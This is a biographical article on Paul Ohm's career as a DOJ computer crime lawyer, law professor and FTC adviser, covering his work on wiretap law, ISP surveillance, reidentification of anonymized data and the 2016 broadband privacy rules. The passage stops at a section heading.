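# Paul Ohm: from computer programmer to Georgetown technology law professor

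## From computer programming to the Justice Department, 1994–2005

Paul Ohm is an American law professor who writes about privacy, surveillance, computer crime and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He teaches at the Georgetown University Law Center in Washington, D.C., where he is a faculty director of the Institute for Technology Law and Policy. He was a computer programmer before he became a lawyer. Most of the known facts about his early career come from his *Curriculum Vitae*, from about 2014, and from official biographies such as Georgetown Law's.

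### Yale, RAND and UCLA

Ohm graduated from Yale in 1994 with a B.S. in computer science and a B.A. in electrical engineering. He then spent two years at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government. His CV lists his job there as "Computer Programmer." Georgetown Law describes work closer to systems administration, saying that before law school he "helped administer and protect the computer networks" of both RAND and Yale. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, includes both kinds of work in its biography *Paul Ohm*, which describes him as a programmer and network systems administrator for several years after college.

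These accounts are broadly compatible. A programmer at a research organization in the mid-1990s could easily have looked after servers as well as written code, and a CV entry has room for only one job title. The Yale work is harder to place. Ohm does not list it on the CV, and he may have done it as a student, before he had either degree. "Several years" is also generous for 1994 to 1996, when RAND is the only employer he lists. The distinction between programmer and administrator has some bearing on his later career, because administrators deal with server logs, other people's mail and intruders. Programmers can often ignore these, but all three came up often in Ohm's first years as a lawyer.

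Ohm earned his law degree from UCLA in 1999. He was an articles editor of the *UCLA Law Review* and won two prizes. That spring he taught a UCLA course called "Cyberlaw: The Bill of Rights and the Internet." The law review published his student article, "On Regulating the Internet: Usenet, a Case Study," the same year. Usenet is a system of discussion groups, older than the web, in which servers pass copies of messages to one another. No single company or agency runs it, so a government that wants to regulate it has no central operator to license or sue. This makes Usenet a hard test for any general theory of internet regulation.

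Ohm then clerked for two judges, helping them with their cases. He worked for Judge Mariana Pfaelzer of the federal trial court in Los Angeles in 1999–2000, and for Judge Betty Binns Fletcher of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in 2000–01.

### The Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section

In 2001 Ohm joined the Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section (CCIPS), the Justice Department unit in Washington that handles computer crime and electronic evidence. He was hired through the department's Honors Program, which recruits lawyers fresh from law school or a clerkship, and stayed until 2005. A trade-press profile, MLex's *Privacy Corner*, describes computer programming as "the perfect segue" into the job.

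The section was young and fairly small. It grew out of a five-attorney Computer Crime Unit formed in 1991 and became a section in October 1996, according to the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Criminal Division's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section Celebrates 20 Years* (2016). A USENIX conference slide from the year Ohm arrived, *The Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section*, put the staff at 24 attorneys. By 2016 there were more than 40.

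Attorneys in the Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section (CCIPS) prosecute some cases themselves, usually alongside a US attorney's office, but much of their work supports other people's cases. They train agents, comment on draft legislation and advise on how to gather electronic evidence lawfully. The Justice Department's web page on CCIPS lists guidance on collecting such evidence among the section's three main goals. According to the department's manual on searching and seizing computers, at least two CCIPS attorneys were on duty during business hours in Ohm's time to take questions from agents and prosecutors. Ohm's colleague Nathan Judish led the revision of the manual that followed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and the preface lists Ohm among seven CCIPS attorneys who helped edit it.

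According to his CV, Ohm also taught repeatedly in the Justice Department's "Basic Computer Crime" course and in its seminar for Computer and Telecommunications Coordinators, the prosecutors in each US attorney's office who specialize in computer crime cases. He taught computer crime as an adjunct at American University in 2003 and 2004 and at George Washington University in late 2004.

There is little public record of Ohm's own casework. On his CV, he calls himself a "trial attorney" and names no prosecutions. Georgetown Law calls him a "federal prosecutor." Both are fair descriptions of a CCIPS lawyer, but "federal prosecutor" may suggest a career of jury trials, whereas the surviving documents show briefs, training and legal advice.

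### The Fourth Amendment and the two computer statutes

Georgetown Law names three bodies of law that Ohm worked on at CCIPS. The oldest is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. It requires a warrant to rest on probable cause and to describe the place to search and the things to seize. Under the Supreme Court's test, the government conducts a "search" only when it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

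Courts first applied that test to computers by comparing them to closed containers. According to the Justice Department manual, an agent who would need a warrant to open a briefcase will generally need one to read the files on a laptop. The comparison's obvious weakness is that a disk may hold thousands of unrelated files. The Fifth Circuit treated a whole disk as one container, so once private citizens had looked at some of its files, the police could examine the rest without a warrant. The Tenth Circuit was stricter, ruling in a 1999 case that an agent with a warrant for evidence of drug sales had exceeded the warrant by spending five hours looking for child pornography instead. Information held by someone else, such as an internet provider, raised another difficulty, because a person who gives up control of information may also lose the constitutional protection for it.

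The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. The Congressional Research Service, in *Cybercrime*, describes it as a law about computers as victims, rather than computers that merely hold evidence of another crime. The act's central section outlaws seven kinds of conduct, including trespass in a government computer.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA) governs when the government and others may intercept or obtain electronic communications. It has three main parts, and the protection varies a good deal between them:

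- The Wiretap Act, which dates from 1968 and which ECPA extended to e-mail, covers the contents of messages in transit. Unlawful interception is a felony, and investigators need an especially demanding court order.
- The Stored Communications Act covers messages and account records that a provider is holding. Investigators need a warrant, a lesser court order or only a subpoena, depending on what they want.
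- The pen register provisions cover the real-time collection of information about a communication other than its contents, such as the numbers a person dials. A government lawyer need only certify that the information is relevant to an investigation.

One inquiry can involve several of these rules at once. In the manual's example, a government employee is suspected of misconduct. Investigators who want his old e-mails from the server must follow the stored-communications rules. If they watch his internet use as it happens, the surveillance rules apply, and a search of his office computer raises Fourth Amendment questions. To advise them correctly, a lawyer has to know what the computer is doing at each step.

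### United States v. Councilman

The best-documented case from Ohm's time at CCIPS depended on that kind of detail. Judge Lipez (2005), in *United States of America v. Bradford C. Councilman*, set out the facts as prosecutors alleged them. Councilman was vice president of Interloc, a listing service for rare and out-of-print books that also provided e-mail accounts to book dealers. In January 1998 he told employees to copy all mail that Amazon sent to those dealers. Interloc's systems administrator changed the instructions for procmail, the program that sorted arriving mail into mailboxes, so that it put a copy of each Amazon message where Councilman could read it before delivering the original to the dealer. The scheme captured thousands of messages, and Councilman and his staff routinely read such messages, hoping for a commercial advantage.

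A grand jury indicted Councilman in July 2001 for conspiring to violate the Wiretap Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The government later dropped the hacking count, so the case depended on whether he had "intercepted" an "electronic communication." Both sides agreed that the messages were in the memory or on the hard disks of Interloc's computer when procmail copied them. Councilman argued that they were therefore in storage and outside the Wiretap Act. He pointed out that Congress had defined "wire communication," which covers telephone calls, to include electronic storage, but had not done so for "electronic communication." The trial judge accepted the argument and dismissed the charge in 2003. A panel of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, agreed two to one in 2004.

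The government asked the full court to rehear the case, and Ohm was one of six lawyers named on the request. In *Petition of the United States for Rehearing and for Rehearing En Banc*, Sullivan, Levenson and colleagues compared e-mail to a pail of water passed from hand to hand in a bucket brigade. Each computer along the route holds the message for a fraction of a second and then passes it on. Under the panel's reading, legal protection would start and stop along the way.

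Several of the petition's arguments were ordinary points of statutory interpretation. Congress had listed four exceptions to "electronic communication," and storage was not among them. The telephone definition mentioned storage because Congress had wanted to protect voice mail after delivery. Another argument came from the history of the technology. The 1982 technical standard for e-mail already included temporary storage, four years before Congress passed ECPA. If a moment in storage removed a message from the Wiretap Act, the e-mail protections would have been nearly worthless from the start. The petition also warned that this reading would let providers read their customers' mail without criminal liability and let the government collect e-mail in transit without meeting the Act's extra requirements.

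That last warning is striking because the Justice Department was asking for a rule that would bind its own agents. Orin Kerr, a law professor who had left the department in 2001, explained the stakes in *United States v. Councilman*, a series of posts on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. As he understood it, the FBI usually installed its network wiretapping devices at points where messages are stored for an instant. Under the panel's decision, it could have done so with at most an ordinary search warrant, and in some settings with no warrant. Kerr represented a coalition of civil liberties groups in the case, on the same side as the government.

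The full court reversed in August 2005, and its opinion lists Ohm among the lawyers on the government's brief. Judge Lipez, who had dissented from the panel's ruling, wrote for the majority. He held that the missing words proved little because the two definitions were not parallel. Congress had written the telephone definition by amending a 1968 text and the other from scratch. Kerr welcomed the result but thought the ruling remarkably narrow. The court had decided that a message in storage could still be an electronic communication, which he considered an easy question, and had avoided the harder question of what "intercept" means on the internet.

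Ohm's name appears on a brief that argues for stronger e-mail privacy, though the filings do not show which passages he wrote. The case concerned a change that a systems administrator made to a mail server, work similar to Ohm's own before law school.

### E-mail "warrants"

Ohm published one law review article while he was at CCIPS, "Parallel-Effect Statutes and E-Mail 'Warrants': Reframing the Internet Surveillance Debate," in the *George Washington Law Review* in 2004. The article is about the overlap between surveillance statutes and the Constitution. ECPA required a warrant for some stored e-mail when it was uncertain whether the Fourth Amendment protected e-mail held by a provider. Congress can amend that statutory requirement, but it would be bound by a constitutional one.

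Ohm returned to the relationship between ECPA and the Fourth Amendment eight years later, in *Electronic Surveillance Law and the Intra-Agency Separation of Powers* (2012). He described the Fourth Amendment as a binary rule, under which an act of surveillance either is a search or is not. ECPA added levels in between, which brought judges into some cases where the Constitution alone would have left the police free to act. In 2010 the Sixth Circuit had held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of stored e-mail, and Ohm predicted that most other appeals courts would follow.

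### The FBI's tracking software

FBI documents also show the kind of questions that reached CCIPS. They concern a program that the FBI tricked suspects into installing so that it could learn the internet address of a computer it could not otherwise locate. The journalist Kevin Poulsen obtained 152 heavily redacted pages under the Freedom of Information Act, and Ohm commented on them in *FBI's Spyware Program*, a 2009 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

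Ohm was most interested in a page from a 2002 CCIPS memo. Its writer accepted that the technique was valuable in some cases but warned that "it is being used needlessly by some agencies." Needless use raised difficult legal questions for no benefit and risked having a court exclude the evidence. Ohm said only that "somebody at CCIPS" wrote the memo during his time there, and stressed that his comments were personal.

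The FBI appeared to be getting search warrants before it installed the program, and Ohm thought a warrant was probably enough to collect a computer's internet address and information from its Windows settings. He wrote that the FBI probably also needed a pen register order to trace addresses in real time, and many of the documents mentioned only a warrant. He did not think the omission mattered much in practice, since an agent with probable cause could almost certainly get the second order, but he still asked why the bureau was being "so sloppy."

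Ohm drew on his technical background in another passage. An FBI unit had told colleagues in Pittsburgh that it could use a "wireless hack" to obtain a list of the files on a computer, but not their contents. Ohm wrote that this "smells like a legal constraint, not a technical one," and wondered if a lawyer had been drawing distinctions based on probable cause. His guess was sensible, because someone who can list the files on a machine can often read them too.

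Ohm's 2012 essay, which draws on his observations at CCIPS, uses the same kind of software to show how police may experiment with a technique for years before a judge hears of it. Courts usually review a technique only when prosecutors use the resulting evidence against a defendant. Until then, lawyers inside the Justice Department decide what the law allows. Ohm wrote that CCIPS and the Office of Enforcement Operations, which advises on wiretaps, shared this work but tended to divide the questions and seldom debated the same one. He proposed that they deliberate together more often, so that a new form of surveillance would get a second opinion and the attention of more senior officials. By his own account, his evidence was largely anecdotal, and he had left the department seven years earlier.

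## Professor at Colorado: code, surveillance and anonymized data, 2006–2012

Ohm left the Justice Department in 2005 and became a law professor at the University of Colorado in Boulder. According to his CV, the appointment began in spring 2006, though a directory profile gives August 2005. The CV also dates one of his Colorado projects from 2005, so he may have had some connection with the school before he joined the faculty. He received tenure in 2011.

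Ohm directed the initiative on information technology and intellectual property at Silicon Flatirons, the law school's technology policy center, and organized conferences there on network monitoring, open-source software and internet privacy law. He held a courtesy appointment in the university's telecommunications program, and in 2007 he wrote a paper with the computer scientists Doug Sicker and Dirk Grunwald on the legal problems facing researchers who monitor networks. When he joined the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker in 2008, he described his subject as "software as a regulator of behavior," which covers most of what he wrote in these years.

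### Fear of the superuser

Ohm had spent four years among computer crime prosecutors before he wrote *The Myth of the Superuser* (2008). He used "superuser", the Unix name for the account with full control of a computer, to mean a hacker so skilled that technology cannot constrain him, who is hard to find and knows the loopholes in the law. Ohm accepted that such people exist but argued that policymakers exaggerate their power and pass broad, ambiguous laws to catch them. Prosecutors can then use those laws against ordinary users who have done nothing seriously wrong.

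Ohm cited a study by two University of Washington professors as evidence that the fear was out of proportion. Nextgov's *Busting the Myth of the Superhacker* (2007) reported the study's finding that organizational mismanagement played a part in 60 percent of reported losses of personal records, and hackers in 31 percent. The study counted incidents, so these figures don't show whether hackers took more records each time.

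Ohm also blamed experts in computer security and internet law, who in his view exaggerated as readily as laypeople. He called for better research on how likely online harms are and proposed an "anti-Precautionary Principle," a presumption against new laws aimed at superusers. The usual precautionary principle supports acting against an uncertain danger before anyone has proved it, but Ohm wanted proof first. This position caused him some difficulty two years later.

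He had tried out the argument in April 2007 as a guest blogger on The Volokh Conspiracy. So many readers disliked the word "Superuser" that he nearly changed it to "Superhacker."

### Programming as legal scholarship

In 2009, Ohm estimated that at least twenty tenure-track professors at American law schools, including two at Colorado, had once worked as programmers. He thought it a shame that most of them rarely wrote code any more. In *Computer Programming and the Law*, a Freedom to Tinker post introducing his essay on the subject, he argued that scholars who program can develop better tools and data for their research.

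Ohm wrote the essay itself as a program, using a technique called literate programming. The author writes an explanation for human readers and places pieces of code wherever they fit best in the text. A separate tool then extracts the pieces and assembles them into a working program. The essay contained 350 lines of Perl, a language popular for processing text, and Ohm called it "the world's first law review article that is also a working computer program." However, he had pasted the text into Microsoft Word for the editors of the *Villanova Law Review*, and he warned in the essay that the extraction tools would not work directly on that copy.

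*That's a New One*, a short April 2009 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, raised a more serious doubt. The writer could not see what Ohm's agenda added to empirical legal studies, which already used data and statistics to study law. The objection is fair for programs that collect and count court opinions, but it is weaker against Ohm's other suggestions, which included using code to communicate ideas and to test scholarly claims.

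James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, later developed that side of the agenda. In *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), he presented his work as partly an answer to Ohm's call, but made the more ambitious claim that the theory of programming languages can help explain law itself, because lawyers and programmers both use precise words to build complex abstractions. One of his examples is Orlando, a programming language for transfers of property. A student can enter a gift "to A for life, then to B," change the wording or the order of events, and see who owns what, which ordinary statistical work on court decisions does not allow.

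### Internet providers

Ohm drew most visibly on his knowledge of wiretap law in *The Rise and Fall of Invasive ISP Surveillance*, which he posted as a draft in August 2008 and published in 2009. Internet service providers (ISPs) carry nearly everything their customers send or receive online. Some American ISPs had planned to sell information about their customers' web surfing to advertising companies, but had retreated under pressure from Congress. Ohm thought the law should still be tougher, according to GigaLaw's *Professor Urges Tough Laws on ISP Surveillance* (2008).

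He proposed a test that separates what an ISP needs to do from what it merely wants to do. He also connected privacy to network neutrality, the debate over whether ISPs may favor some internet traffic over other traffic. An ISP that wants to discriminate among its customers' communications usually has to inspect them first. Ohm argued that broad wiretap laws therefore already imposed a form of neutrality, and that both sides had missed this because they debated only economics and innovation.

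In an essay for Canada's privacy commissioner, Ohm (2009) wrote that nothing in society threatened privacy as gravely as the ISP. He considered ISPs a greater threat than Google. Computerworld's *Do ISPs pose a bigger online privacy threat than Google?* reported his view along with some disagreement. By 2010 he thought search companies also needed new regulation.

### Reidentifying the governor

Ohm posted a draft of *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010) well before it was in print. Within about two months, it was the most downloaded new law paper of the previous year on SSRN, a site for academic papers, according to Computational Legal Studies' *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2009).

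The article is about anonymization, which means removing or altering details in a dataset so that nobody can identify the people in it. Reidentification means identifying one of them anyway, usually by matching the dataset with other data. Computer scientists had worked on reidentification for about fifteen years, and Ohm set out to explain their results to lawyers.

His main example comes from Massachusetts. In the mid-1990s a state agency that bought health insurance for public employees gave researchers the records of their hospital visits. The agency deleted names, addresses and Social Security numbers but left nearly a hundred other fields, including birth date, sex and ZIP code. Governor William Weld assured the public that patients' privacy was safe. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, knew that Weld lived in Cambridge. For $20 she bought the city's voter roll, which gave each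 voter's name and address along with the same three details. Weld's details narrowed the roll as follows:

| Voters remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| Everyone on the Cambridge roll | 54,805 |
| Those with Weld's birth date | 6 |
| Men among them | 3 |
| Men in Weld's ZIP code | 1 |

Weld was the only person on the voter roll with his combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code, so a hospital record that matched all three was probably his. Sweeney used the match to link his name to the diagnoses and prescriptions in the hospital file, then sent the governor his record.

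Programmers call this kind of match an inner join, after the database command that pairs rows from two tables when chosen fields have the same values. Ohm explained it with a table of twelve invented patients. One of them, Forest, is a white man born on October 23, 1964. Anyone who knows his birth date can find his complaint, shortness of breath. If the hospital releases only the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code, three patients fit Forest's description, each with a different complaint. This protects Forest's privacy better, but researchers can no longer use the data to study exact ages or neighborhoods.

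Sweeney also calculated that ZIP code, sex and full birth date uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans. Ohm reported this figure, and also that another researcher, Philippe Golle, could not reproduce it and found 61 percent for 1990 and 63 percent for 2000.

### AOL and Netflix

In 2006, two companies released data that contained no birth dates. AOL published 20 million search queries from 650,000 people and replaced each user name with a number, which let researchers follow one person's searches over three months. Two *New York Times* reporters did the same with User 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes in a particular subdivision and several people named Arnold. They soon found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers.

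Two months later Netflix released 100 million movie ratings from nearly half a million customers and offered a million dollars for a better recommendation system. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas, showed that someone who knew two of a customer's ratings, and their dates to within three days, could pick out that customer's record 68 percent of the time. They also compared the data with the public ratings of about fifty Internet Movie Database users and found two people who were almost certainly in both. Although this was only a small demonstration of the method, it exposed viewing histories that hinted at politics and religion.

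When Netflix announced a second contest using customers' ages, sexes and ZIP codes, Ohm publicly urged the company to cancel it. According to MediaPost's *FTC Taps Privacy Scholar Who Blasted Netflix, Carrier IQ*, he was the first to warn about the contest. Netflix dropped the plan in March 2010, after customers had sued and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had become involved.

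### "Useful or perfectly anonymous"

From these cases and the theory behind them, Ohm concluded that "data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both." Any data useful to a researcher may also help an adversary who holds the right outside information. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork had proved a version of this, though her own example was a harmless breach. If someone already knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, a published table of average heights reveals her height. Ohm agreed that regulating such tables would be foolish.

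He worried more that linked data would accumulate. Once someone has linked two databases, they can use the combined record to help identify people in a third. Even a match between movie ratings can connect a real name to a pseudonym on a support site for abuse victims. Ohm thought that almost everyone had at least one damaging fact about them stored in some computer, and he called the potential collection of these facts the "database of ruin."

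The legal consequences were large because most privacy statutes depended on anonymization. The US health privacy rule exempted records once a hospital removed or altered eighteen kinds of identifier. Ohm compared this method to whack-a-mole because researchers would always find another identifying field. European law had the opposite problem. It covered all "personal data," so if almost any data could identify someone, it would cover almost everything.

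Ohm rejected three simpler remedies. Punishing only those who cause harm would come too late, because nobody can unlink databases once copies are in circulation. He thought better technology would help, and he praised systems that add a little random noise to their answers to researchers' questions, but these were slow, costly and unsuitable for some work. A ban on reidentification would fail because a company could secretly match two databases.

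He wanted regulators to assess the risk in each setting instead, then weigh it against the benefits of sharing the data. They would consider how the holder had treated the data, whether the release was public, how much data there was, who had a motive to reidentify people and how trustworthy the recipients were. Ohm also wanted a basic privacy law for every American business that handles data, with stricter duties for credit agencies, data brokers and search companies, whose huge collections make data easy to link.

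His plan for medical research was in one respect more permissive than existing law, because it would let verified researchers share complete records, including birth dates and full ZIP codes, under new controls and penalties. A researcher who received the data could not pass it on, and drug companies' marketing departments would face much tighter limits.

### The critics

Khaled El Emam, a specialist in health data, objected in 2009 that Ohm had drawn broad conclusions from badly anonymized datasets. Ohm replied in the published article that AOL and Netflix were sophisticated companies and that less expert data handlers were probably doing worse. He added that better methods could not protect data that people had already shared.

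Jane Yakowitz, then a visiting professor at Brooklyn Law School, made a broader attack in *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011). She argued that Ohm had misread the computer science and undervalued public research data, which had informed debates on welfare, crime and education. She knew of no case in which anyone had improperly reidentified a person in a research dataset. She proposed legal immunity for organizations that took basic anonymization steps and heavy penalties for anyone who deliberately reidentified a person.

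The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Ohm argued against a ban, people who succeed in reidentifying data can keep quiet about it. But that secrecy also leaves Ohm without evidence that reidentification is common. Ohm and Yakowitz also disagree less about theory than their rhetoric suggests. Yakowitz maintained that data can be both useful and safe, which is compatible with Ohm's claim if "safe" means a small risk rather than none.

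In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia, reexamined the Weld case. He pointed out that the 54,000 people Ohm had given as Cambridge's population was roughly the size of its voter roll, and that the city had nearly 100,000 residents. An unregistered man with Weld's birthday could therefore have lived in the same ZIP code. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 there, and the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)^173, or about 62 percent.

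That figure probably understates Sweeney's success, because the roll had already ruled out the registered men. About 35 percent of Cambridge adults were not on it. If the same was true of men Weld's age, roughly 61 were unlisted, and the chance of a correct match rises to about 85 percent. Barth-Jones's other point, that news coverage could confirm the match without any voter roll, is harder to answer. Weld had collapsed in public in May 1996, and newspapers had reported his hospital, tests and diagnosis, which few patients experience.

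Barth-Jones also used Ohm's earlier work against him, suggesting that the skilled "data intruder" was another superuser. Ohm had anticipated this in *Broken Promises of Privacy*. He accepted that his claim had to meet a high standard of proof, but argued that reidentification took no special power. Most people who had taken a database course could do it with Microsoft Excel or Access, and bored bloggers had picked through the AOL data. This answers the objection about skill well, but does less to settle how often anyone would bother to reidentify data, which was the kind of evidence he had demanded in 2008.

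### The dispute since then

Rubinstein and Hartzog (2016), in *Anonymization and Risk*, divided the experts into pragmatists, who measure how often attacks succeed, and formalists, who want mathematical guarantees against any adversary. Pragmatists could cite a test on about 15,000 properly anonymized patient records, in which experts correctly identified two people. A review of fourteen attacks found a much higher average success rate, 26 percent, but the successes typically involved small datasets that did not meet existing standards. Formalists could cite mobile phone records, in which four places and times are enough to single out 95 percent of users. Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) argued that released data becomes more vulnerable with time, as methods improve and other datasets appear, so an attack success rate that is low today may not stay low.

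Events have since supported that warning. In a simulated attack on its own published statistics, the US Census Bureau confirmed that it had correctly identified 52 million people, about 17 percent of the population, compared with 0.0038 percent in its previous test. By 2025–26 researchers were also using language models to reidentify patients from clinical notes, and had found that a diagnosis alone can provide clues to a patient's identity after the usual identifiers are removed.

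Anonymization is still useful, mainly for questions about groups much larger than the person or household that needs protection. For detailed records of individuals, such as location histories and medical notes, the evidence now supports Ohm's view. In 2010 he guessed that most privacy experts might need five years or more to give up their faith in anonymization. That was too optimistic, since many still defend it as one safeguard among several.

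### Practical projects

In 2006 Ohm and Tim Wu of Columbia Law School founded AltLaw, a free public database of federal court opinions. It was the kind of tool Ohm had in mind when he urged law professors to write software.

In 2009 Ohm and three colleagues asked for a copyright exemption on behalf of the computer scientist Alex Halderman. US copyright law generally forbids people to break the digital locks on protected works, even to study a security flaw. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions and, according to Ohm's CV, granted a new one for security research in response to the request.

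In 2006–07, Ohm gave unpaid legal advice to the plaintiffs' side in *Hepting v. AT&T*, a suit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, over allegedly illegal wiretapping by the National Security Agency. He had recently advised government investigators on surveillance law. He was later the main author of a brief for law professors in *Rehberg v. Paulk*, a 2010 case in the federal appeals court in Atlanta. By his account, the brief helped persuade the judges to amend an opinion that would have done more damage to Fourth Amendment privacy.

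## The Federal Trade Commission and Georgetown Law, 2012 to today

In 2012 Ohm returned to government at the FTC, which had taken an interest in Netflix's second contest. He took leave from Colorado and started on August 27 as a senior policy advisor on consumer protection and competition in internet and mobile markets, according to the University of Colorado Law School's *Professor Paul Ohm Named Advisor to Federal Trade Commission* (2012).

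He worked in the Office of Policy Planning, which develops long-range policy and advises staff on cases that raise new or complex questions. The office also organizes workshops, writes reports and sends comments to legislatures, courts and other agencies, according to the FTC's website. A 2012 FTC organizational chart lists just eleven people in the office, and Ohm is the only senior policy advisor among them.

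The FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, said he wanted Ohm's "keen insights on how the law applies to technology and privacy issues." The agency had been hiring outside experts to add to its knowledge of these subjects. Benton's *FTC names Internet privacy expert as senior adviser* mentions Tim Wu, Ohm's partner on AltLaw, among the scholars who had advised the agency before Ohm.

### Children's privacy and "The Big Picture"

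Ohm helped the FTC update its rules under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires many websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Leibowitz later called him "a critical part of our FTC team" on the project, in testimony recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *FCC Overreach* (2016), but did not say which parts Ohm had worked on. The commissioners made the final decisions on the rules.

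The FTC's *The Big Picture* (2012) is the transcript of a December 2012 workshop in which Ohm took part. The workshop was about technologies that can record nearly everything a person does online, such as deep packet inspection, which lets an ISP read the contents of its customers' traffic. The FTC wanted to know whether ISPs needed stricter rules than browsers, operating systems and advertising networks, some of which can collect almost as much.

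This was close to the subject of Ohm's article on ISP surveillance, but the workshop was not his idea. The FTC had promised it in March 2012, before he arrived, and another division organized it. His influence was clearer in the opening remarks, where Commissioner Julie Brill borrowed his phrase "database of ruin" to explain how detailed profiles could damage people's jobs, finances and reputations.

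Ohm co-moderated a panel on what consumers know and want. Lorrie Faith Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, said most people she had interviewed knew little about the data companies collected, apart from what they typed into forms themselves. Almost none of the more than 1,500 people she had surveyed recognized the icon advertisers used to tell people about tracking.

Stu Ingis, a lawyer for the Digital Advertising Alliance, preferred to judge consumers by what they bought. He cited another study in which 30 percent of people recognized the icon, which he considered a fine result after a year and a half. Ohm asked whether he valued price signals more than asking people directly. Ingis said companies should look at several things, but that customers abandon businesses whose practices they dislike. Christopher Calabrese of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that a market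 works this way only if customers know about the practices. Ohm moderated their argument and did not say whom he agreed with.

### Defending the FTC

Ohm left the FTC in 2013 and returned to Colorado. In February 2014 he testified at a House hearing for the agency's centenary, published as *The FTC at 100* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2014). Competition Policy International (2014) then invited the witnesses to expand on their comments. In *The FTC as Guardian of Privacy and Data Security*, Ohm (2014) argued that Congress should leave the agency's powers largely as they were.

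Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. Critics thought this standard was too vague. Ohm replied that the agency used its power carefully and brought mostly clear-cut cases. It had only 1,100 employees and had received more than two million complaints in 2012, so it could investigate very few of them. He also cited the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, who had found that all but two of more than 150 privacy-related cases ended in a settlement. That figure fits his argument, but companies may also settle weak cases because settling is cheaper than a lawsuit.

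The hotel group Wyndham refused to settle, arguing that the FTC had no authority over data security. Ohm called this a "jurisdictional sideshow." Drawing on his experience helping to defend several large computer networks, he wrote that Wyndham's security appeared to have been far below industry standards. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's authority in 2015.

Ohm also preferred the FTC's gradual approach over detailed regulations. He argued that privacy depends heavily on context and that expectations change with each new technology. Privacy lawyers already studied the FTC's settlements much as litigators study court decisions, and could tell their clients what the agency expected.

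He did want Congress to confirm the FTC's authority over data security, give the agency more power to impose civil penalties, pay for more technologists on its staff and broaden the legal meaning of "unfair." Under a 1980 policy statement, emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Ohm thought this was out of date and pointed to a case the FTC had brought against the maker of software that rental stores hid on laptops. The software had secretly filmed customers in their homes, including people who were partly undressed. Most of the harm was emotional, but Ohm thought the agency had been right to call the practice unfair.

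### The broadband privacy rules

Ohm taught at Georgetown as an adjunct in spring 2013 and moved there full time in July 2015. His Colorado professorship ended the same month, according to Silicon Flatirons. In his first year at Georgetown, speaking as an independent academic, he supported a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposal in a dispute over the rules for ISPs.

The FCC regulates telephone companies, and Section 222 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 protects the information they hold about their customers. In 2015 the FCC put ISPs in the same legal category, common carriers. This made ISPs subject to Section 222 and removed them from the jurisdiction of the FTC, which has no power over common carriers. A divided FCC voted to propose new privacy rules on March 31, 2016, according to Next TV's *Georgetown Professor Praises FCC CPNI Approach*. Ortega (2016), in *House Committee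 Hearing on FCC Privacy Rules*, wrote that the main requirement was for ISPs to get explicit permission, or "opt-in" consent, to use or share certain customer data. The proposal allowed some uses without this consent, such as providing the service itself.

Ohm defended the proposal before a House subcommittee on June 14, 2016, and a Senate committee on July 12. His written Senate testimony, Ohm (2016), in *Statement of Paul Ohm*, gives four reasons to hold ISPs to a higher standard than other internet companies:

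- History: American law has almost always required carriers, from the postal service to telephone companies, to respect the privacy of what they carry.
- Choice: People can change search engines easily, but about 51 percent of Americans had only one provider of fast fixed broadband. In rural areas, only 13 percent had more than one.
- Visibility: An ISP handles every packet of data that a customer sends or receives through its network. Google and Facebook lose sight of people who leave their sites, unless the next site shares data with them.
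- Sensitivity: ISPs can learn whom people communicate with, what they read and, on mobile networks, where they go.

Encryption was the main technical dispute. Leibowitz, by then co-chair of the 21st Century Privacy Coalition, a group of large communications companies, told the House that 42 of the top 50 websites already encrypted their traffic. In his Senate testimony, Ohm cited a study in which more than 85 percent of popular health, news and shopping sites did not encrypt browsing by default. Both figures could be right, since the largest sites adopted encryption early.

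Ohm also explained what an ISP can still see when a customer's web traffic is encrypted. The usual kind of encryption hides which article the customer is reading on a newspaper's website, but not the site's domain name, how often the customer returns, how long each visit lasts or roughly how much data passes. For a specialized blog or a clinic, the domain name alone may reveal what the customer is interested in. Ohm compared this record to a list of dialed telephone numbers, which Congress had protected in 1996 and which usually reveals less.

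When a representative asked what ISPs were collecting, Ohm mentioned his computer science degree and his two years as a programmer and systems administrator. He then described NetFlow, which records connections across a network. He conceded that using these records for targeted advertising would take further engineering, but thought ISPs hoped to do it. Leibowitz said ISPs were not using deep packet inspection to collect browsing histories.

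Ohm's best argument was that if customers' data was still valuable to advertisers, it was still a threat to privacy. If encryption really hid customers' habits, ISPs would have little to sell, and the rules would cost them little. Doug Brake of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposed the rules, agreed that ISPs could see the domain names. But he thought ISPs should be free to use them under the FTC's approach, because targeted advertising could benefit customers.

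### The case against the rules

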